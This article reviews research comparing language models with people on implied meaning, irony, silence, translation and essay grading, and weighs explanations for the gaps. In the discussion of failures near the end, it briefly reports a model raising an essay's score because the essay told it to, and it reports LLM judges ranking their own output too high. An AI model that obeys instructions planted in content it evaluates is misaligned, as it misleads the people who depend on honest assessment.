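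On the 400 hardest items, people scored 88%, OpenAI's o3 67%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 65% and GPT-5 62%. The researchers therefore tested strong reasoning models of 2025, but none from 2026. (Their introduction credits GPT-4o with 76%, but the table of results has 62%.)

The choice of items exaggerates the gap between models and annotators. Arai and Ren chose some of the hard items because models and annotators disagreed on them, which lowers the models' scores. The four-in-five rule also ensures that the annotators score at least 80%, because the correct answers come from them. On all the annotated items, GPT-4o reached 82%.

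The errors are more informative than the scores because many of them were not literal readings. In one item, a younger sibling is struggling with heavy groceries and an older one confidently asks, "Do you need me to carry some of your shopping?" People took this as a kind offer, but a model chose "You clearly can't handle that by yourself." In another, a parent who had ignored a child's request for louder music asks the child, with a sheepish expression, to turn down the volume. People took this as a request to turn down the volume, but a model took it as an apology for not considering the child's love of music. These models inferred more than the situation supported, which a tendency towards literal meaning cannot explain.

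Instructions to reason through the situation step by step raised the score of GPT-5 nano, a small model, from 41% to 73% on the full set. They hardly changed the larger models' scores.

*When Contextual Inference Fails* (2026) varies the speaker instead of the scene. Models followed building instructions from "Pragmatic Pia", who leaves out details that a listener can infer, and "Literal Lisa", with whom the same inferences often lead to mistakes. With Pia, a GPT model filled in the missing details as expected 98% of the time, a Claude model 92.4% and a Gemini model 88.8%. With Lisa, the models did not reliably learn to hold back these inferences. They still leaned towards the contextually likely interpretation and also began to make erratic moves.

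### Taking an implied meaning back

People also have to notice when a speaker withdraws a suggestion. In an example from *Evaluating Communicative Belief Updates in Large Language Models* (Spinoso-Di Piano, Dankers and colleagues, 2026), Bo asks whether he can help, and Aya replies, "I think Cai was looking for someone to buy drinks." Bo can infer that he could help by buying them. Aya then adds that Cai must have got around to it by now, which should make Bo less sure of that inference.

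The researchers collected 271 such cases and asked five people to rate how likely each implied belief was on a seven-point scale, with or without the cancelling remark. They tested GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 with and without reasoning, along with open-weight models. To pass the combined test, a model has to assign the implied belief a higher probability than its opposite, then lower that probability after the cancelling remark. The table shows separate results for short exchanges written by researchers and for recorded telephone conversations.

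| Task | People | Best model |
|---|---|---|
| Written exchanges, recognising the implied belief | 91% | 81% (GPT-5.4 with reasoning) |
| Written exchanges, both steps | 90% | 76% (Qwen3 32B with reasoning) |
| Telephone calls, recognising the implied belief | 78% | 60% (Llama 3.3 70B) |
| Telephone calls, recognising the cancellation | 92% | 84% (Qwen3 32B with reasoning) |
| Telephone calls, both steps | 72% | 40% (Qwen3 32B with reasoning) |

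Real conversation is clearly harder, for people as well as models. One caller says, "We're close to the golf course," which is meant to imply that the family plays golf near home, but many listeners would want more evidence before concluding that.

The scoring may understate the GPT models' performance. The researchers could not read these models' exact probabilities, so they asked each question ten times and counted how often the answer was "true". If a model answers "true" all ten times, its score cannot rise when a later remark strengthens the belief, and a small loss of confidence may not change the count either. People's ratings, averaged over five readers, can show much smaller shifts. GPT-5.4 responded correctly to only 32% of strengthening remarks and 32% of cancelling ones, and the method may account for some of its errors. The researchers could read the open-weight models' probabilities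 directly, which avoids this problem, but those models also trailed people on the telephone calls.

In another check, the researchers removed the sentence containing "some" from each item, and Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B still gave the expected "not all" answer every time. A conclusion such as "Not all places nail them for tax" is plausible without that sentence, so a perfect score on these items doesn't show that a model inferred anything from the speaker's words. The cancellation step is a better test because the model has to change its answer.

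### Silence, gestures and television dialogue

If someone asks a friend for help moving house and gets no reply, most people would take the silence as a refusal. *Unveiling the Limits of Large Language Models in Inferring Pragmatic Meaning* (Eo and Lim, 2026) tested language models on replies without words. It represented silence as three dots, facial expressions as emoji, and movements as descriptions in brackets, such as pointing to a broken laptop when told to write a report.

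Six undergraduates chose the expected meaning 91% of the time. The best model, Qwen 2.5 72B, scored 76%, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 54% and GPT-4o 46%. The only large reasoning model tested, o3 from 2025, scored 73%. When the reply was a spoken excuse such as "Oh, my legs hurt", people scored 99% and o3 96%, so o3 could follow an indirect refusal in words.

In a closer look at three models, over half of the errors were vague descriptions, such as "A is asking a question, and B is not responding to it." That describes the silent reply accurately, but the refusal is a better answer because the prompt asked for the underlying intent and told the model to assume that both people were taking the conversation seriously. All four models retested without that assumption did worse. Telling models to reason step by step helped some and hurt others. It lowered GPT-4o's score by more than 30 points,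 often because the model chose literal interpretations. A few worked examples improved the larger models' scores.

The strongest result for a model comes from *PILAPS* (Cao, Korhonen and Liu, 2026), a test of 1,886 questions in English and Mandarin Chinese. Part of it uses scenes from two television comedies, *The Big Bang Theory* and the Chinese series *My Own Swordsman*. The questions ask for the right punchline, the meaning of an ironic remark, or what a speaker hints at by breaking a rule of conversation, such as by giving an irrelevant answer. Ten native speakers of each language, all from the University of Cambridge, took the same questions. The table shows the share of answers that matched the expected one.

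| Task | Native speakers | Gemini 3.5 Flash | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Average of eight models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humour, English | 66.0% | 78.3% | 61.7% | 41.7% |
| Irony, English | 85.0% | 95.0% | 85.0% | 54.4% |
| Broken rules, English | 79.0% | 86.7% | 65.0% | 52.7% |
| Humour, Chinese | 66.5% | 85.0% | 78.3% | 42.3% |
| Irony, Chinese | 90.0% | 95.0% | 78.3% | 52.3% |
| Broken rules, Chinese | 91.0% | 90.0% | 88.3% | 49.0% |

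Gemini 3.5 Flash beat the native speakers on five of the six tasks and was one point behind on the sixth. Cao and colleagues had switched off the models' built-in reasoning or reduced it to a minimum, so the results don't show how the models perform with full reasoning. Each task has only 20 questions, so a single question is worth five points. The researchers changed the characters' names and shortened the scenes, but the scripts are widely available and the correct punchline is the original one, so a model may have remembered some of the jokes. Memory is less likely to explain the irony results, because the researchers wrote those answer options themselves.

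Averages over all eight models don't show how well Gemini did, because four of the models, from the Llama and Qwen families, have eight billion parameters or fewer and scored between 17% and 50% on these tasks. *PILAPS* reports that models make more literal errors than people. On Chinese irony, literal readings made up 76% of the models' errors and 15% of the native speakers'. But the native speakers made only about 20 errors, so their 15% is three answers. The models' 76% also combines Gemini's few errors with the many errors of weaker models.

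Models from Chinese companies scored higher in Chinese (70.7%) than in English (67.4%), while the other models fell from 66.1% in English to 56.3% in Chinese. A good English score is therefore a poor guide to how a model will interpret hints in another language.

### Training models to consider what the speaker didn't say

If a friend comes back from a concert and says, "The hall was lovely," you will probably guess that the music was poor, because a friend who had enjoyed the music would have mentioned it. In *PRAGREST*, Park, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained models to compare a remark with what the speaker could have said instead.

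Qwen3-14B wrote 6,000 short scenes, each with a question about what someone meant, and the researchers kept the half that the model rated best. The model then answered these questions with instructions to consider alternative remarks. The researchers trained it on its successful answers with the instructions removed, so that it would learn to consider alternatives unprompted. They then rewarded it for answers that it judged correct itself. Another version went through the same stages with a general instruction to think about the speaker's meaning.

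| Test | People | Before training | General instruction | Comparing alternatives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seven kinds of non-literal meaning, from Hu and colleagues | 86.4% | 81.7% | 84.6% | 85.8% |
| Indirect yes-or-no answers, from Ruis and colleagues | 86.2% | 82.7% | 84.3% | 86.5% |
| Words that stand for something related | 80.0% | 71.8% | 76.2% | 80.3% |

The training raised scores on these three tests by an average of 5.5 points, closing nearly all of the gap. The version with the general instruction gained about three points, so practice accounts for more of the improvement than the comparison of alternatives. Mathematics scores stayed about the same. Park and colleagues also found gains in Qwen3-8B, Gemma 4 E4B and gpt-oss-20b.

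These results are for small and medium-sized models on short English items. The training has not been shown to help with telephone calls or silence, or to improve the strongest models. Those models have less to gain on these tests, since GPT-4 had already reached 86.5% on the yes-or-no answers in 2023.

It also corrected only some of the errors. On the test from Hu and colleagues, answers that missed the speaker's intention fell from 40 to 22 and overly literal ones from 30 to 15, but inferences that went beyond the evidence did not become less common. A model that has learned to look for hidden meaning still has to recognise when there is none, as in the example of the older sibling who only wanted to carry the shopping.

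## Explanations for the gaps, tested against the cases

Researchers have explained the gaps between models and people in at least six ways. Some blame training on text alone, others blame a shortage of text in certain languages, and a few think the tests are at fault. Each explanation implies that models should fail on some texts and succeed on others, so the nine cases above can help to choose between them.

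### Training on text alone

The best-known argument that language models cannot learn meaning comes from *Climbing towards NLU* (Bender and Koller, 2020). Bender and Koller define form as the part of language that people can see or hear, such as marks on a page. They define meaning as the link between an expression and what a speaker wants to achieve with it, which lies outside language. They write this link as a set of pairs (e, i), where e is an expression and i an intent. "Can you pass the salt?" belongs to several pairs, one with the intent of getting the salt and perhaps another with a doctor's intent of testing a patient's arm. Understanding means finding i when given e. Because text contains only the expressions, they argue, a program trained only on text cannot learn the pairing, however much text it gets.

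In Bender and Koller's thought experiment, two people stranded on separate islands exchange messages through an underwater cable. A very clever octopus taps the cable, learns to predict the replies, then cuts in and impersonates one of them. It manages small talk well, but when the other islander describes a coconut catapult she has invented and asks for suggestions, it can offer only stock praise because it does not know what a coconut or a rope is. When a bear attacks her and she asks how to make a weapon out of sticks, it cannot help. Bender and Koller did not expect more text to solve the problem, because people always have new things to say and no stock of remembered replies can cover them all.

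They also said that the claim does not apply to systems trained on reading-comprehension questions, because those data link texts to correct answers. They wrote that if programs trained on text alone ever translated accurately, this would mean that accurate translation does not require understanding. Today's chatbots have had further training on requests, good responses and human ratings, so the argument probably does not cover them.

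Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, reply that a word's meaning comes mostly from how its concept relates to other concepts. "Postage stamp" gets its meaning roughly from the fact that someone pays for the stamp and puts it on a letter so that the letter gets delivered. No collection of objects fixes that meaning, because a stamp could be made of glass, too small to see, or purely electronic. Text is full of such relations, and a model that has learned them has part of the meaning. On this view, the octopus knows something about coconuts, though not what they look like.

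A different reply concerns only whether a model's words refer to anything. Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, imagine a student, Luke, who has read only one sentence about the mathematician Peano, which wrongly credits him with Gödel's proof that arithmetic is incomplete. If Luke repeats it, he says something false about Peano, whereas ants whose tracks happen to spell the same sentence say nothing about anyone, because Luke got the name from people whose use of it goes back to Peano. A model's training text has the same history, so its "Peano" may refer to him too. Mandelkern and Linzen do not claim to have proved this, because it depends on whether a model counts as a member of the community that uses the word.

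Neither reply predicts how well a model will do on a test. Luke's word refers to Peano, but Luke would still fail an exam about Peano. Researchers have not settled the dispute. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) cites a 2022 survey in which about half of the language-processing researchers agreed that a model trained only on text could understand language in some non-trivial sense.

### Knowing a language and using it

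*Dissociating language and thought in large language models* (Mahowald, Blank and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes formal from functional competence. Formal competence is knowledge of the language itself, including what its words mean and how sentences combine them. Functional competence is the use of language together with abilities not specific to language, such as reasoning, knowing how the world works, keeping track of a story and working out what other people think.

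The distinction is based on evidence from the human brain. The areas that respond when people read sentences do not respond when people do arithmetic or think about someone's state of mind. Some patients who have lost nearly all their language to a stroke can still play chess.

Mahowald and colleagues judged that models were close to people in formal competence in English but uneven in functional competence. If they are right, a model will use a construction correctly but miss what follows from it. For example, models handle the form of "the better the syntax, the better the semantics", but when told that the syntax has improved, they can fail to conclude that the semantics has too. The researchers did not think these abilities were out of reach, and expected specialised training to help more reliably than size alone.

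Mahowald and colleagues divide what people usually group together as "nuance". They count the meanings of words and sentences as formal competence, where they expect models to do well. They split pragmatics between formal and functional competence, depending on whether the hearer has to reason about the speaker.

### The pull of likely text

In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) reasoned that because language models learn to predict the next word, they should do better when the right answer is likely text, even on tasks where likelihood has nothing to do with the answer. They tested this on a cipher that moves each letter 13 places along the alphabet. GPT-4 decoded 51% of the messages when the hidden text was an ordinary sentence and 13% when it was an improbable string of words. Its errors also tended towards more familiar text, such as "Annabeth" for "Annathon".

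The reasoning follows from Bayes' rule, applied here to translation:

P(translation | source) ∝ P(source | translation) × P(translation)

The first factor on the right measures how well the translation fits the source, and the second measures how common such a sentence is. If Czech texts use the feminine word for "nurses" 20 times as often as a masculine one, and the model treats the words "men's world record" as eight times as likely when the nurses are men, the feminine translation is still favored by 20 to 8. The clue affects the model's estimate, but not enough to change the translation. If the model treated those words as 100 times as likely when the nurses are men, the masculine translation would be favored by 100 to 20. McCoy and colleagues claim only that a network should behave as if it did this calculation whenever it is unsure, not that it actually does it.

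They claim that unlikely answers are harder for models, not impossible. In a follow-up, *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) tested o1, an early OpenAI model trained to reason at length. It did better overall, but its accuracy on the cipher ranged from 47% for the least likely messages to 92% for the most likely ones. People also favor likely answers to some extent. For example, many readers take "The mother gave the candle the daughter" to mean that the daughter got the candle.

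### Context that is missing or unused

People who answer a question often know who is asking, where and why. If the prompt leaves this out, a model may answer poorly because it lacks these facts rather than because it misunderstood the question. Adding them should then fix the answer.

*LLMs Infer Cultural Context but Fail to Apply It When Responding* (June 2026) complicates that prediction. The experiment used conversations with hints about which of ten countries the user came from. It tested whether models could identify the user's background and whether they used the units customary there when answering a question about a picture. Without hints, the models almost never identified the background, but they got the units right in about 30% to 60% of cases by guessing from the picture. A single indirect hint raised their accuracy on the background to around 80%, while their use of the right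 units improved much more slowly. With more hints, they identified the background almost perfectly but still lagged on the units. Stating the background outright narrowed the gap for every model except Llama, which seemed not to connect the countries with the right units.

For most of these models, then, the context was available and they could infer it, but they did not apply it unless the prompt spelled it out.

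### Too little text

Models learn best from languages with vast collections of text, which most languages lack. If this explains the gap between models and people, the gap should be widest in languages with little text and in specialised kinds of writing, whether or not the passage contains anything subtle.

Some comparisons of languages are weak evidence for this explanation. *Does Language Model Understand Language?* (Acharjee, Aich and Ali, 2025) compared models' and people's ratings of how similar two sentences were in meaning. Llama 3.3's ratings correlated with people's at 0.81 in English and 0.42 in Bengali. But the Bengali scores are consistent with a test of only 11 sentence pairs, and another model, Llama 4 Scout, had a higher correlation in Bengali than in English. Models' near-total failure on articles in Fon and their errors on Galen's rarest words are much stronger evidence.

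### Faults in the measurement

The last explanation is that the gap comes from the test. Goldberg and colleagues made this criticism of the Dentella study. If they are right, better marking, fairer conditions and clearer instructions should shrink the gap.

Bad measurement can also favour the models. Zouhar and colleagues had six LLMs grade the translations in the Last Translation Benchmark and compared the rank each gave itself with the rank the others gave it. Without the contributors' rules, five of the six ranked themselves too high, by 9.7% to 27.7% of the number of systems ranked. With the rules, the excess fell to between 4.4% and 9.0%. The sixth, Gemini 3.1 Pro, ranked itself too low both times.

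### Nine cases and six explanations

In the table, "fits" means the result went the way the explanation predicts, and "fails" means it went the other way. "Open" means the explanation makes no clear prediction or the evidence is mixed. These judgements are rough because few of the researchers designed their experiments to compare explanations.

| Case | Text alone | Form without use | Likely text | Missing context | Scarce text | Measurement |
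|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General translation | open | open | open | open | open | fits |
| Last Translation Benchmark | open | open | fits | fails | fails | fails |
| Literature and ancient texts | open | open | open | open | fits | fails |
| Nonsense essays and e-rater | fits | open | open | open | open | fails |
| LLMs as essay raters | open | fits | open | open | open | open |
| Writing test questions | open | open | open | open | open | open |
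| Dentella's short questions | open | fits | open | open | open | fits |
| Passages and novels | open | fits | open | fails | fits | open |
| Implied meaning | open | fits | fails | open | open | open |

Every entry in the row for test questions is open because nobody has shown a gap to explain. Models predict readers' mistakes badly, but experienced question writers have not tried the same task.

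The first column is nearly all open because of the limits that Bender and Koller set. E-rater fits their argument well, since it measures little except form and gave top marks to nonsense. Among LLMs, GPT-3 is the closest thing to a test. It was trained only to predict text and barely beat guessing on indirect answers, while models with further training did much better, which is roughly what Bender and Koller would expect. GPT-5's results contradict a broader claim. Dentella and colleagues suspected that models answer specialist questions from memory without a solid grasp of language, and so stumble on easier ones, but GPT-5 then answered all of their easy questions correctly.

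**Missing context.** Reviewers for the Last Translation Benchmark accepted an example only if an expert translator could get it right from the same input, so the input contained the necessary information or a translator would already know it. Yet the models failed most of the examples until they saw the contributors' rules. Missing context better explains the errors on the Soviet film quotations, which a bare list of the famous lines reduced.

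The models in the translation test gained little from writing their own rules first, which suggests that their errors were also not simply a failure to apply something they could have named. The models in the cultural experiment, by contrast, could usually identify the user's background. GPT-4 showed a similar lack of awareness when McCoy and colleagues asked it to rate the difficulty of 15 tasks it had just got wrong. On a scale from 1 to 10, it rated every task a 1.

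Models' tendency to produce likely text predicts the direction of the error in the nurse example, where all three systems used the common feminine word. This explanation fits well but is unconfirmed, because nobody has measured whether the benchmark's correct translations are generally less probable than the wrong ones. A shortage of text in the language explains the errors poorly. Excluding English, 59% of the language entries in the collection belong to the two groups, out of six, with the most text. Contributors chose the languages, so this figure does not measure difficulty, but it shows that leading systems also make these mistakes in languages with plenty of text.

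**Likely text and the lawn-mowing promise.** Most people take a promise of money for mowing the lawn to mean that the money comes only if the lawn is mowed. Models that followed the most common interpretation would do the same, but about half of those tested kept to the logical meaning, which doesn't rule out payment for an unmown lawn. Longer reasoning may explain this, since in the experiments on "some" and "or", models often moved away from the common interpretation as they reasoned for longer.

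This result is weaker evidence against McCoy and colleagues' explanation than it seems, because their follow-up found that training in reasoning weakens models' bias toward likely text. This helps models decode ciphers, but in conversation the likely interpretation is often the one the speaker intended, and a model that reasons its way past it ends up further from what people understand.

Faulty measurement can make a gap look larger or smaller than it is. Correcting the marks on the models' long answers in the Dentella study removed a good part of the gap, as Goldberg and colleagues had argued. In literary translation, better judges widened the gap, because professional translators favoured the published translation far more often than students who counted errors did. The LLM judges of the Last Translation Benchmark also gave good marks to translations that failed its rules. Faulty measurement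 is therefore a reason to distrust the size of a reported gap, but it cannot explain gaps in general, because in the two translation cases it hid one.

**Form without use.** Mahowald and colleagues' explanation fits the cases in the table best. They classed the meaning of simple sentences as formal competence, which should be easy for a strong model, and by late 2025 it was. They expected models to have trouble keeping track of long stories, and the models of 2024 did worst on claims that depended on a whole novel. They also thought targeted training might teach some kinds of pragmatic inference, and in 2026 Park and colleagues closed most of a small model's gap that way.

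This success is partly due to how broad the functional category is. Reasoning, knowledge of the world, story tracking and social understanding cover nearly everything a reader does beyond decoding sentences, so almost any remaining error counts as functional. The claim that performance is "uneven" is also hard to disprove. The account would be easier to test, and more useful, if it specified which of the four abilities will improve last. *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* (2025) tests the account more directly by looking for the division inside the networks. It suggests that if formal and functional abilities share the same mechanisms, models may need new architectures or training methods to separate them.

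### How much "nuance" explains

The table has no column for the usual explanation, that models miss semantic and pragmatic nuance, because it overlaps with several of the existing columns. It also often only restates the result. Most examples in the Last Translation Benchmark have a semantic or lexical label, but the labels were added after the systems had failed on those examples. Since a mistranslation is by definition a mistake about meaning, saying that the systems failed because they missed the meaning doesn't explain the failure.

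The explanation can be wrong when people use it to claim more than this. If models overlook what speakers leave unstated, their errors should be too literal. Many are, such as the translation that turned a Korean customer into the seller's grandmother. But the explanation doesn't predict that models will also find hints that aren't there, as they did when they found an insult in a kind offer to carry someone's shopping. The training that halved one model's literal errors did not reduce its far-fetched ones.

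Several of the clearest failures did not involve tone or shades of meaning. Grok left out parts of Pali scriptures. Other models got the Greek word for sage wrong, could make almost no sense of an article in Fon, marked down slang despite instructions to ignore style, and raised an essay's score because it contained an instruction to do so.

The idea that models miss nuance best fits the remaining errors when the words are common, the language has plenty of text, and competent people mostly agree on the answer. The promise about the lawn meets all three conditions, as do some of the tests with telephone conversations and many of the sentences that readers found clumsy in machine-translated novels, though readers of novels agree less. In these cases it is fair to say that models miss something people notice. But this description reveals little about the cause, since the lawn experiment shows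 that the same model can find the ordinary meaning and then abandon it.

### What a real prediction would look like

McCoy and colleagues predicted from how language models are trained that the models would decode ordinary messages more easily than odd ones, and then tested the prediction. Nothing in the cipher itself would make ordinary messages easier, because the decoding procedure is the same for both. A test of nuance as an explanation should likewise specify in advance which items models will fail, in which direction, and what result would count against the idea.

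In the nurse example, the English sentence only implies that the nurses are men, and the correct Czech word is the less common one. Missed nuance and a bias toward likely text therefore both predict an error. A sentence stating outright that the nurses are men would distinguish the two explanations, as would the example of the promise about the lawn.

| Item | Clue | Right answer | Missed nuance predicts | Pull of likely text predicts |
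|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nurses who "share the 100m men's world record" | Implied | Less common word | Error | Error |
| Nurses, "both men", who share a world record | Stated | Less common word | Success | Error |
| Money for mowing the lawn | Implied | Usual interpretation | Error | Success |

The lawn results support missed nuance as an explanation, at least for the models that kept to the logical meaning, but several others gave the expected answer. The version with "both men" is the more interesting test, and the contributors' rules come close to it. However, the rule for this sentence also forbids the wrong word, so a model can pass by avoiding that word without inferring anything from the clue.

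A full experiment would need hundreds of such pairs in several languages. Before running any model, the researchers would ask people how much each answer depends on something unstated, and discard items on which people disagree. They would match the pairs for length and word frequency, and include items with no hidden meaning to catch models that over-interpret. Human translators or readers would take the same test with the same instructions.

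If missed nuance explains the gap, models should fall further behind people as the ratings rise, most of their errors should be literal, and the gap should nearly disappear when the text states the hidden point. If models did just as badly on the plain versions, missed nuance would not explain the gap on those items, however subtle the sentences seemed.
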